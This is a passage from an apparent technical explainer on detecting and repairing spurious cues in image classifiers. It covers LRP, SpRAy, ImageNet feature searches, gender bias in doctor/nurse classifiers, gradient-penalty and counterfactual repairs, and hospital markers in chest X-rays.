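The maps that exposed the tag came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the pixels. Each pixel p receives a relevance R_p, and a conservation rule requires these to add up to the score:

Σ_p R_p = S

This resembles the completeness of Integrated Gradients, but there is no baseline image. LRP applies the rule at every neuron. Beginning with the class score, each neuron j passes its relevance back to the neurons i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

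R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · R_j, with z_ij = a_i · w_ij

Here a_i is the output of neuron i and w_ij is the weight of its connection to j. Suppose neuron j has two inputs and a relevance of 2. One input responds to the tag, with an output of 1 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 3. The other responds to the horse, with an output of 2 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1. The tag input therefore receives three quarters of the relevance, or 1.5, and the horse input receives 0.5. The same step repeats in each layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

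Negative contributions can make the shares very large. If a third input contributes −3, the contributions add up to 1 and the three inputs receive 6, 2 and −6. These shares still add up to 2, but they grow without limit as the sum of the contributions approaches zero. Several variants of the rule prevent this. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The αβ-rule divides separate amounts among the positive and the negative contributions. With the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for the deep network (α = 2, β = −1), the two positive inputs share 4 and the negative one gets −2, so the three receive 3, 1 and −2.

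LRP can also explain classifiers that aren't neural networks. The Fisher-vector classifier has no weighted connections between the patch descriptions and the pixels, so LRP spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its area. This makes the maps coarse, but they were precise enough to single out a corner of the image.

Under certain conditions, LRP is the same as gradient times input. The network must have only ReLU or linear units, no biases (constants added to a neuron's input), and max-pooling that passes all the relevance to the largest value. Every layer must also use the basic rule with ε = 0. Let c_j be the derivative of the class score with respect to neuron j's output, and suppose that R_j = a_j · c_j. This holds at the top, where the relevance is the score and the derivative is 1. For an active neuron without a bias, Σ_i z_ij is equal to a_j, so it cancels:

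R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / a_j) · a_j · c_j = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · c_j = a_i · c_i

The last step uses the chain rule, summing over the active neurons. The relation therefore holds at each layer down to the pixels, where it gives the pixel value times the input gradient.

Biases can make a large difference. The two-input wolf classifier from earlier,

S = 4·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5) + a

has a bias of −0.5. At s = 0.9 and a = 0.4, the three terms contribute 3.6, −1.6 and 0.4 to the score of 2.4. The only question is what happens to the −1.6. If the bias counts as an input that can take a share, LRP agrees with gradient times input. If it doesn't, as in the formula above, the snow receives the whole −1.6.

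| Method | Snow | Animal | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.4 | – |
| LRP, bias takes a share | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| LRP, bias takes no share | 2.0 | 0.4 | – |

The last row matches the effect of removing the snow, but the match depends on how the network computes its score. The classifier S = 2 − 4·ReLU(0.5 − s) + a gives every picture the same score as the original, and its ReLU returns 0 at s = 0.9. The animal is then the only input with a nonzero contribution, so LRP assigns the whole score of 2.4 to the animal and nothing to the snow. An LRP map alone is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear, and the horse case is convincing mainly because of the edited pictures.

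Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer LRP to gradient maps, and compared the two on a network that played the video game Breakout. The gradient maps were bright around the ball rather than on it, and didn't respond to a tunnel through the bricks, even though the network's strategy depended on that tunnel. This result fits the difference between sensitivity and attribution, but it doesn't show whether a gradient map would have missed the source tag.

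### Sorting the maps of a whole class

Looking at maps one by one isn't practical for thousands of pictures. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), introduced in the same article, sorts them into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
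3. Link every map to the maps most similar to it. This produces a network of links, called a graph.
4. Use the graph's eigenvalues to estimate how many separate groups it contains, and assign each map to a group.
5. Inspect the pictures and maps in each group.

The fourth step is spectral clustering. Let w_ij be the strength of the link between maps i and j, or 0 if there is none, and let W be the table of these numbers. D is a table with each map's total link strength on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is

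L = D − W

The number of its eigenvalues that are exactly zero equals the number of groups with no links between them. Take four maps, with a link of strength 1 between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. With an additional link of strength 0.1 between the second and third maps, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is exactly zero now, but the jump after the second still indicates two groups. The name for such a jump is an eigengap. (Lapuschkin and colleagues use a rescaled Laplacian, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

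For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse maps, the analysis found four groups, with relevance mainly on:

- the horse and its rider
- a source tag in an upright picture
- hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions
- a source tag in a wide picture

The deep network's horse maps formed only one group, and so did the horse pictures when the researchers clustered them directly. The tag is too small to make two photographs look alike, but it can dominate their maps.

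The two tag groups reflect the same cue. SpRAy separates them because it compares where the relevance lies, and resizing puts the tag in different places in upright and wide pictures. It could also group two different cues together if they appear in the same corner. A cue that appears in every picture of a class might not produce an eigengap. In the 2016 wolf experiment, where every training wolf had snow behind it, the maps could all have marked the ground and formed a single group. SpRAy is best suited to cues that affect only part of a class, as the source tag did.

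Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises the classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The grouping is automatic, but people have to recognise a bright corner as a source tag and decide that hurdles shouldn't count as part of a horse. The researchers already knew about the tag before they used SpRAy on the horse pictures, so finding it again was a test of the method rather than a discovery.

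### The padding around aeroplanes

SpRAy revealed a previously unknown cue in the deep network, which had ignored the source tag. The network's heat maps for aeroplanes separated into distinct groups, and in one small group the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture, where there was no aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they earlier looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

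The cause was a step in preparing the pictures. The network accepts only square inputs, so a program extended each photograph to a square by copying the pixels at its edge. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this added smooth blue bands at the top and bottom. The network had learned to treat such bands as evidence of an aeroplane.

To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced the copied pixels with other kinds of padding and left the photograph itself unchanged. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score of aeroplane pictures. Random noise lowered it most, a random uniform colour less, and sky blue least. Cropping the picture to a square lowered the score too, but cropping also removes part of the scene. On pictures without aeroplanes, uniform sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score, and bands at the top and bottom raised it more than bands at the sides.

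These results are good evidence that the network used the padding, because the score depended on the padding's texture and colour as the explanation predicts. But the network relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves. For each class, the researchers divided the average positive relevance outside the hand-drawn boxes around objects by the average inside them. The deep network's ratio for aeroplanes was low, so averaging over the class would have hidden the cue that clustering revealed.

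### Searching ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million training pictures, so two later searches started with features inside a network instead of individual saliency maps. Both used a robust ResNet-50, made by adversarial training, which uses pictures with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The internal features of robust networks more often match something a person can name.

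Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for spurious features using the 2,048 neurons in the layer just before the class scores. For each class, they multiplied every neuron's average output by its weight in the class score and kept the five neurons with the highest products. Crowd workers then saw the five pictures in which each neuron was most active, with heat maps of where it responded, and judged whether the marked feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious.

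Heat maps alone didn't always show the workers which feature activated a neuron. One heat map covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. The workers therefore also saw versions of the pictures that a program had altered to make the neuron more active. In the cougar picture, the alteration made the wires more prominent. These altered pictures give some information about what pattern activates a neuron, which an ordinary saliency map lacks.

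Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for a more specific problem. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the class prediction when the object is absent. Instead of single neurons, they used combinations of neurons whose contributions vary together across a class's training pictures. The class score is a sum of these components and a constant:

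S_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

The components come from principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. One component of "hummingbird" was high for pictures with a bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the class's training pictures. For each component, a program altered a plain grey image to increase α_l. If the altered image showed a feeder without a bird and the network still confidently predicted "hummingbird", the feeder was probably harmful.

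| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes searched | 232 | 1,000 |
| Candidates per class | 5 neurons | 10 components |
| Who judged them | five crowd workers for each neuron | one researcher, with a second checking the finds |
| Spurious features found | 160, in 93 classes | 322, in 233 classes |

Neuhaus and colleagues report that the human work took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The totals are not directly comparable, because the two searches used different definitions and different candidates. None of the top five neurons for "hummingbird" from a robust network used in the earlier work revealed the feeder.

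The groups also tested their findings differently. Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions and measured the loss of accuracy in ordinary networks as well as the robust one. They didn't black out the regions because networks haven't learned from pictures with black patches, so the patch itself might cause an error. For "drake", a male duck, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the clean pictures correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced this by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 for noise on parts of the duck. Across all the classes, however, noise on spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise on object regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between spurious and object features. The test can't show whether a network would still predict the class from a spurious feature if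 the object were absent.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested this with real photographs, searching a collection of nine million for ones that contained the cue but not the object. Several ordinary networks labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some of the feeder pictures showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. The pictures had no added masks or noise, so editing can't explain the errors.

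They also built a test set with 75 such pictures for each of 100 cues. For every network, they measured how well its class probability separates these pictures from real examples of the class. Their measure, AUC, is how often a random real example gets a higher class probability than a random picture with only the cue. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

| Network | Trained on the 1,000 classes only | Trained first on a larger version of ImageNet |
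|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The larger version has classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags, which may explain part of the improvement. But cues for "flagpole" and "bookshop" still caused errors in networks trained on it. The values are useful for comparing networks, but they don't show how often a feeder causes an error in everyday use, because the researchers included a picture only if at least two of four chosen networks made the mistake.

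In both searches, a program proposed candidate features and collected more pictures with the same feature, but people decided which features were spurious. That decision isn't always obvious. Water isn't part of a duck, but someone who sees a blurred shape on a pond may reasonably use the water to guess what it is. The definition by Neuhaus and colleagues avoids some of this difficulty, because a prediction of "hummingbird" is wrong if the picture contains no hummingbird.

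### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now build on a network trained on pictures without class labels. This network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a small classifier trained on labelled pictures uses this list. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) asked in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* whether the representation itself can favour spurious cues.

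There is no class score to explain at this stage, so they explained the similarity between two pictures. It is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in their representations:

y = Σ_k Φ_k(x) · Φ_k(x′)

Their method, BiLRP, applies LRP to each number in both lists and multiplies the results for every pair of regions. Suppose each picture's representation is a single number. The first picture's number is 3, with 2 from a logo and 1 from a truck. The second picture's number is 4, with 3 from a logo and 1 from a truck. The similarity is their product, 12. The two logos contribute 6, the two trucks contribute 1, and the mixed pairs contribute 5 in total.

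For two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that their similarity in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, came from a text logo in the lower left corner. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself. With fish, all three responded to the people in the pictures and hardly to the fish. (A version of CLIP for medical images relied on text in X-rays.)

The researchers then trained small classifiers on these representations to tell apart eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They tested the classifiers on the original pictures, on truck pictures that all had the logo added, and on only the fish pictures that contained people.

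| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, only with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo test is an intervention test, like the sports car test, and only CLIP clearly lost accuracy, as its map suggested. The fish test selects pictures instead of changing them. Pictures with people may be harder to classify for other reasons, and the network trained with labels also lost two points on them. Such reasons are a less likely explanation for the much larger loss for Barlow Twins.

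Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these cues less to the data than to the training task. Reading text in a picture helps a model match the picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise that two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the centre is often enough for that. The data still matter, because a logo can help to identify garbage trucks only if it appears with them more often than with other trucks. But a cue that the training task favours can affect every classifier built on the same representation.

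BiLRP doesn't require anyone to suspect a cue beforehand, but people still had to interpret its maps, recognise the text or the fishermen, and design a test for each cue.

Another experiment in the same article examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which measures how far a picture is from pictures of defect-free products. The LRP maps marked the defects but also parts of the background. Dividing the relevance by level of detail showed that the background share came mostly from the finest detail, which a map of locations could not show. When the researchers resized the pictures with a method that smooths such detail, the proportion of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

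Kauffmann and colleagues say they show "for the first time" that such effects are widespread in learning without labels. This claim is too strong for defect detection and similar tasks, since *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found these effects in every model it examined.

### Searches in vision transformers

Vision transformers allow a different intervention test. They can process fewer tokens than usual, so a program can leave out a patch instead of painting over it. This avoids LIME's problem of choosing a mask colour.

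In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove the 196 patches of a correctly classified picture one at a time. A patch's influence is how much the probability of the correct class falls when it is removed. They then use a hand-drawn box around the object to calculate two ratios. A-TSI is the average influence outside the box divided by the average inside, and M-TSI is the largest influence outside divided by the largest inside. A value above 1 suggests that the prediction relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

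A-TSI and M-TSI can give very different results. Suppose that 40 patches lie inside the box, with an average influence of 0.02 and a maximum of 0.05. Of the 156 patches outside, one contains a watermark and has an influence of 0.20, while the others have no influence. M-TSI is 4, but A-TSI is only 0.06 because it averages the watermark's influence over all 156 patches. A-TSI is close to the ratio that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for aeroplanes, which missed the padding for a similar reason.

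The method would probably work less well for snow, because removing one patch leaves all the others. Kang and colleagues note that removing single patches measures each patch's separate effect but not the interactions between patches. The test also treats everything inside the box as part of the object, including any background in its corners.

In the ImageNet experiments, networks with the same architecture but different training varied substantially in how much they relied on the surroundings. In some classes, many pictures had high values for several networks, often because of watermarks or background artefacts. The calculation and ranking are automatic once the boxes exist, but a person still has to look at the influential patches to tell whether they contain a watermark or a legitimate clue.

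Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train an additional model to reproduce the calculations inside a vision transformer using a large set of features, called concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. This lets them build a graph, called a concept circuit, without starting from individual predictions. The graph shows how strongly each concept tends to influence those in later layers. The strength of a connection is its weight in the additional model multiplied by how often both concepts are active together. A connection with a weight of 2 between concepts that are active together in 1% of cases has a strength of 0.02, while one with a weight of 0.5 and a rate of 40% has a strength of 0.2.

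They checked whether these connections matter by replacing the activity of the ten concepts most strongly connected to a class with its average value. Over 50 ImageNet classes, this reduced CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, whereas doing the same to random concepts didn't reduce it. The effect was smaller for the other two models, whose accuracy fell from 70% to 44% and from 76% to 62%. This is good evidence that the selected concepts contribute to the predictions, but it doesn't test whether the method can distinguish spurious concepts from legitimate ones.

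Chen and colleagues compare the strength of connections between concepts with how often the concepts occur together, which requires no human labels. They describe their work as the first that aims to find spurious correlations without domain knowledge. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as domain knowledge, because SpRAy had already found the aeroplane padding without anyone suspecting it. A program can use such statistics to flag an unusual connection between "snow" and "wolf", but people have to name the concepts by looking at the pictures in which each is most active, and then decide whether the connection is a fault.

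## Doctors and nurses: from a map to a repaired classifier

*Grad-CAM* describes an early attempt to use heat maps to remove a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue. The researchers used the maps to identify a gender bias in a network that distinguished doctors from nurses, then changed the training pictures and retrained it.

### A stereotype in search results

The researchers fine-tuned VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, on the top 250 results for "doctor" and the top 250 for "nurse" from a popular image search engine. The network did well on held-out pictures from the same search engine, but its accuracy on the test set was only 82%. It misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and its heat maps highlighted faces and hair.

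In the search results, 78% of the doctor pictures were of men and 93% of the nurse pictures were of women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set. For a nurse whom both networks classified correctly, the original network's map highlighted the face, while the retrained network's map highlighted the short sleeves. For two doctors whom only the retrained network classified correctly, its maps highlighted the white coat and the stethoscope.

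A rule that labels every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would correctly classify 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses in the search results, or 85.5% on average. This is why testing on held-out pictures from the search engine did not reveal the bias. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, the same rule would be 50% accurate. The first network did much better than that, so it must have used other features as well as gender.

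### What the map contributed

The maps suggested where to look for the bias, but a heat map of a face doesn't show whether the network uses gender, age, skin colour or expression. The errors on female doctors and male nurses, together with a familiar stereotype, pointed to gender.

The count then showed that gender was correlated with the label in the training pictures. It does not show whether the network used gender, because the percentages would have been the same if the network had ignored it.

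The only evidence that the imbalance mattered is the rise in accuracy from 82% to 90% after retraining, and it is incomplete. The paper doesn't give the size of the test set. With 100 pictures, a rise that large could be chance (p ≈ 0.1), but with 500 it almost certainly would not be. There is also no control network, retrained after swapping in equally many new pictures without regard to gender, so the new pictures may have helped partly because they showed more varied clothes or rooms. Separate accuracies for men and women in each class would have been more direct evidence, as would a test that changed only the face in each picture.

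### The same task with a known amount of bias

*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) reports those separate accuracies. Tong and Kagal collected their own doctor and nurse pictures and fine-tuned five copies of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on training sets with different proportions of men and women. They inspected 200 Grad-CAM maps per network, 50 for each combination of job and gender, and counted how many highlighted the face, the head, the hair or headwear typical of one gender.

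The first column gives the share of doctors in the training set who were men, which was also the share of nurses who were women. The averages and percentages come from the published figures.

| Share in training | Accuracy, male doctors and female nurses | Accuracy, female doctors and male nurses | Accuracy, worst of the four groups | Maps that marked face or hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.3% | 59.9% | 57.0% | 19% |
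| 75% | 78.5% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 20% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 16% |
| 25% | 71.8% | 81.0% | 71.4% | 18% |
| 0% | 60.1% | 86.0% | 53.5% | 19% |

The accuracies are strong evidence that the imbalance matters. They also suggest that a repair needn't be perfect, since the network with 75% did as well on its worst group as the balanced one.

The maps showed almost none of this. Maps from the most biased networks marked the face or hair in 38 of 200 cases (19%), compared with 32 of 200 (16%) for the balanced network. Someone would have to inspect more than 1,200 maps from each network to tell these rates apart reliably. Someone with only the biased network would also have no way of knowing the balanced network's rate.

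One possible reason is that Tong and Kagal counted maps that highlight clothing as unbiased, although clothes can reveal gender too. A network that recognises women by their clothes would therefore count as unbiased. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) describes gender cues as so common in image collections that attempts to remove them are "largely infeasible".

The maps were more informative when combined with the errors. When the map of the network trained on only male doctors highlighted the face or hair, the network misclassified 7 of 8 female doctors and 8 of 11 male nurses, but only 3 of 10 male doctors and 1 of 9 female nurses. But this comparison requires knowing each person's gender, and anyone who knows that can compare the accuracies without a map. Tong and Kagal conclude that labelling the pictures by hand works better than inspecting maps when only one attribute is suspected.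 They consider maps more useful when there are many possible attributes, because one map can point to any of them.

Rebalancing also becomes harder as the number of attributes grows. Tong and Kagal collected 200 pictures for each of eight groups, one for every combination of two jobs, two genders and two skin colour categories. Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so ten attributes, including gender and skin colour, would require 2,048 groups and, at 200 pictures each, about 410,000 pictures.

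### Penalising the gradient

Another way to repair a classifier is to leave the pictures alone and change what training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask a person to mark the parts of a picture that should not matter, and then penalise the network for having large input gradients there. Their loss is

L = −Σ_n log P_n(correct class) + λ₁ · Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log P_nk)² + λ₂ · Σ_i θ_i²

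The index n runs over the training pictures, d over the pixel values, k over the classes and i over the network's weights θ. The term before λ₁ is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. In the λ₁ term, the mask A_nd is 1 where a person has marked a pixel as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so the term penalises only gradients in the marked region. The last term keeps the weights small, a common precaution against memorising the training pictures.

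The λ₁ term uses log probabilities because they worked best in practice. They also avoid a weakness of class scores, since a term common to all the scores cancels in the probabilities.

Take a wolf picture with snow brightness s = 0.3 and animal brightness a = 0.4, and fix the husky score at 0. The snow classifier from earlier sections has a wolf score of 4s + a = 1.6 for this picture. Compare it with a classifier that ignores the snow and has a wolf score of 4a, which is also 1.6. Both give "wolf" a probability P of 0.83. With two classes, the derivative in the penalty is

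∂/∂s [log P + log(1 − P)] = (1 − 2P) · ∂S/∂s

where S is the wolf score. A person masks the snow, so A is 1 for s and 0 for a:

| | Snow classifier | Animal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Usual term, −log P | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ∂S/∂s | 4 | 0 |
| Derivative in the penalty, (1 − 2P) · ∂S/∂s | −2.66 | 0 |
| Its square | 7.06 | 0 |
| Loss with λ₁ = 0.03, without the weight term | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The usual loss term can't distinguish the two classifiers, but the penalty gives the animal classifier a lower total loss. In slides for a 2017 talk, Ross and colleagues motivate the method with the same pair of animals, describing a snow detector as an easily found local minimum of the loss and a classifier that compares faces as a "much subtler global minimum". However, if every training wolf stands in snow, the snow detector can fit the training labels just as well, so its ordinary loss can be just as low.

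The method penalises large gradients in irrelevant parts of the image rather than rewarding large gradients in relevant parts, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be. Even a relevant feature can properly have a small gradient when the prediction is far from changing.

Input gradients are also fast enough to recompute throughout training. On a laptop, explaining one small picture of a handwritten digit took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with a gradient. At those speeds, 60,000 pictures would take about 26 hours with LIME and about three seconds with gradients.

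### Grey squares in the corners of digits

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on pictures of digits with a planted cue, a small grey square in a random corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the square's brightness was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 3 had a square of brightness 180 and a 7 had one of brightness 80. In the test pictures, the brightness was random.

On ordinary digits, their small network got 96% of the test pictures right. With the squares added, its training accuracy rose to 99.6% and its test accuracy fell to 55%. Both the gradient maps and LIME marked the square in a picture of a 7 that the network had labelled 3. When the researchers masked the squares and retrained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits. The method clearly worked here, but the cue was small, separate from the digit and easy to mask exactly.

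The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose because people normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out pictures, which here contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the usual term. In their test, a tenfold difference between the two terms hardly mattered, but a far larger λ₁ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

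A person only has to mask some of the pictures. On artificial five-by-five-pixel images with two equally valid rules for classifying them, the researchers had to mask about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the training set, to make the network switch rules. Fifty masked examples were enough if every training batch included some of them.

They also tried a method that doesn't need a person to make the masks. After a network is trained normally, a program masks the places where the network's gradients are largest and trains a new network with the penalty. Repeating this gives a series of networks that rely on different features. On the digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but by the last one the networks had started to use some of the squares again. A person still has to look through the series and decide which network is right for good reasons.

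### Why a small gradient does not rule out the snow

The penalty makes the gradient small in the masked region, which is not quite the same as making the classifier ignore it. Suppose all the training wolves have snow of brightness 0.9 and all the huskies stand on dark ground of brightness 0.1. Let the wolf score be

S = 10·ReLU(s − 0.4) − 10·ReLU(s − 0.6) − 1

This score is 1 for every wolf and −1 for every husky, and it depends only on the snow. It changes only between 0.4 and 0.6, where there are no pictures, and is flat at 0.9 and 0.1, so the penalty is zero for every training picture. A network could therefore avoid the penalty and still rely on snow by flattening its response to snow around the training pictures. The term that keeps weights small discourages such steep changes in the score but doesn't rule them out.

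A large cue can also spread its influence over many pixels. If the score rises by 4 when 10,000 snow pixels all brighten by 1, each pixel may have a derivative of only 0.0004. The squares of these derivatives add up to 0.0016, compared with 16 for a single pixel with a derivative of 4. A larger λ₁ can make up for this, but a value that works for a small tag may be far too low for a snowfield.

Using probabilities can also hide a dependence. In the two-class formula, the factor 1 − 2P is zero when the classifier is undecided, so the penalty disappears no matter how steeply the score depends on the snow. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary and capture importance less well than some other methods.

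After such a repair, a dark snowfield in a gradient map is weak evidence that the classifier ignores snow, because the training was designed to make it dark. The digit experiment is convincing because the researchers measured accuracy on pictures where the cue no longer matched the label. For doctors and nurses, a mask over the face would not cover the clothes, which can carry the same information.

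### Repairs that need group labels

Several widely used methods don't need to know where a cue is, but they need to know which pictures contain it. They divide the training pictures into groups by class and cue, such as wolves with snow, wolves without snow, huskies with snow and huskies without. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compare four of these methods:

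- **Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, instead of the average over all pictures.
- **DFR** (deep feature reweighting) leaves most of the network unchanged and retrains only its last layer, on a small set with equally many pictures from each group.
- **P-ClArC** (projective class artifact compensation) looks for a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the cue, and removes that component from every picture's activations.
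- **RR-ClArC** (right-reason class artifact compensation) finds the same kind of direction but penalises the network's sensitivity to it during retraining. It resembles the gradient penalty, with a learned direction in place of a mask on the pixels.

Some cues, such as a colour cast, have no fixed place in the picture, so a mask can't separate them from the rest of it, but a direction can represent them.

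DFR is hard to apply when a group is rare. If the percentages for the search results apply to 250 pictures per class, there were only about 17 male nurses. A balanced set for DFR would have 17 pictures from each of the four groups, or 68 of the 500 pictures. Seventeen pictures can't represent the full variety of male nurses, and balancing for a second cue would split them into even smaller groups.

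### Generated counterexamples

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, create the missing pictures. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works with counterfactuals, which are pictures altered just enough to change the classifier's prediction:

1. A generative image model alters a training picture until the classifier predicts another class.
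2. A teacher, who may be a person, compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the process starts again.

Suppose the classifier recognises wolves by snow. To change its prediction from "wolf" to "husky", the generator may replace the snow with grass and leave the animal unchanged. The teacher still labels the image "wolf", which adds a wolf on grass to the training set. This is a form of rebalancing that doesn't require anyone to identify the snow bias beforehand or find a photograph of a wolf on grass.

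The altered pictures also show what changed, which a heat map does not. Bender and colleagues argue that heat maps can miss a dependence on size, position or colour profile and can't highlight a feature's absence. The claim about absence is too general, since gradient maps did react to the missing white square in Birchfield's experiment.

They tested CFKD on five sets of pictures:

| Pictures | What the classifier should use | Spurious cue |
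|---|---|---|
| artificial squares | brightness of the square | brightness of the background |
| portraits of celebrities | smile | copyright tag, more or less opaque |
| portraits of celebrities | blond hair | gender |
| tissue samples | cancer cells | traces of the hospital's scanner and staining |
| rat ovaries | type of follicle | not known in advance |

Bender and colleagues report that CFKD did better than the alternatives on all five. It needs no labels for the cue, but someone has to know what defines the class, and a generator has to be able to produce realistic pictures. People can't easily judge thousands of pairs, so the researchers also use artificial teachers. One is a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation, but someone with a biased dataset would rarely have such data.

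### How the repairs compare

Delzer and Bender deliberately made their comparison difficult. They used small datasets, artificial and real, in which the cue almost always went with the label, and the validation pictures had the same bias as the training pictures. They ran every method that needs group labels twice, once with the true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy, the heat-map clustering method that exposed the padding around aeroplanes.

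| Method | What it must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Rebalancing | the cue, and where to find pictures of the rare groups |
| Gradient penalty | where the irrelevant region lies in at least some pictures |
| Group DRO | the group of each training picture |
| DFR | the groups of enough pictures for a balanced set |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | which of a sample of pictures contain the cue |
| CFKD | what defines the class, as judged by a teacher |

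The explanation-based methods (CFKD and the two versions of ClArC) generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved the classifiers most consistently. The labels from SpRAy were often a weak point because its clustering worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. This is a problem for using heat maps to repair classifiers automatically, since Delzer and Bender know of no generally suitable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand.

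The ranking needs independent confirmation. Both researchers helped develop CFKD, the top-ranked method, so their study independently tests only the rival methods. They also applied Group DRO to networks that were already biased, which may have put it at a disadvantage because it normally guides training from the start. They did not test the original gradient penalty. The earlier benchmarks they cite had mixed results, and in some of them ordinary training did at least as well as the special methods.

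Choosing a method's settings was another serious obstacle. If a validation set has only five wolves without snow, the accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and one picture classified correctly by chance can decide which settings look best. CFKD instead chooses settings by the share of altered validation pictures that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. This avoids the shortage of rare pictures, but the choice is only as good as the teacher's judgement.

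## Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Radiology technicians often place a small metal letter in the corner of a chest X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. These letters vary between hospitals and have nothing to do with disease. But if one hospital has far more pneumonia cases than another, a classifier can learn its letter as a spurious cue for the disease, like the source tag in the horse pictures.

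### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether pneumonia classifiers work at hospitals that supplied none of their training pictures. They used X-rays from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
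| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The rates differ partly because the hospitals X-rayed different kinds of patients. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff also use for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana X-rays were of outpatients. Labelling also contributed, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from radiologists' reports counted an X-ray as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

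Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai test X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC (the share of positive-negative pairs in the right order) of 0.861. About nine in ten of the positive X-rays came from Mount Sinai and eight in ten of the negative ones from NIH, so ranking Mount Sinai above NIH puts 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs in the right order. In another 26%, both X-rays come from the same hospital system, and counting half of these ties as right gives about 0.85.

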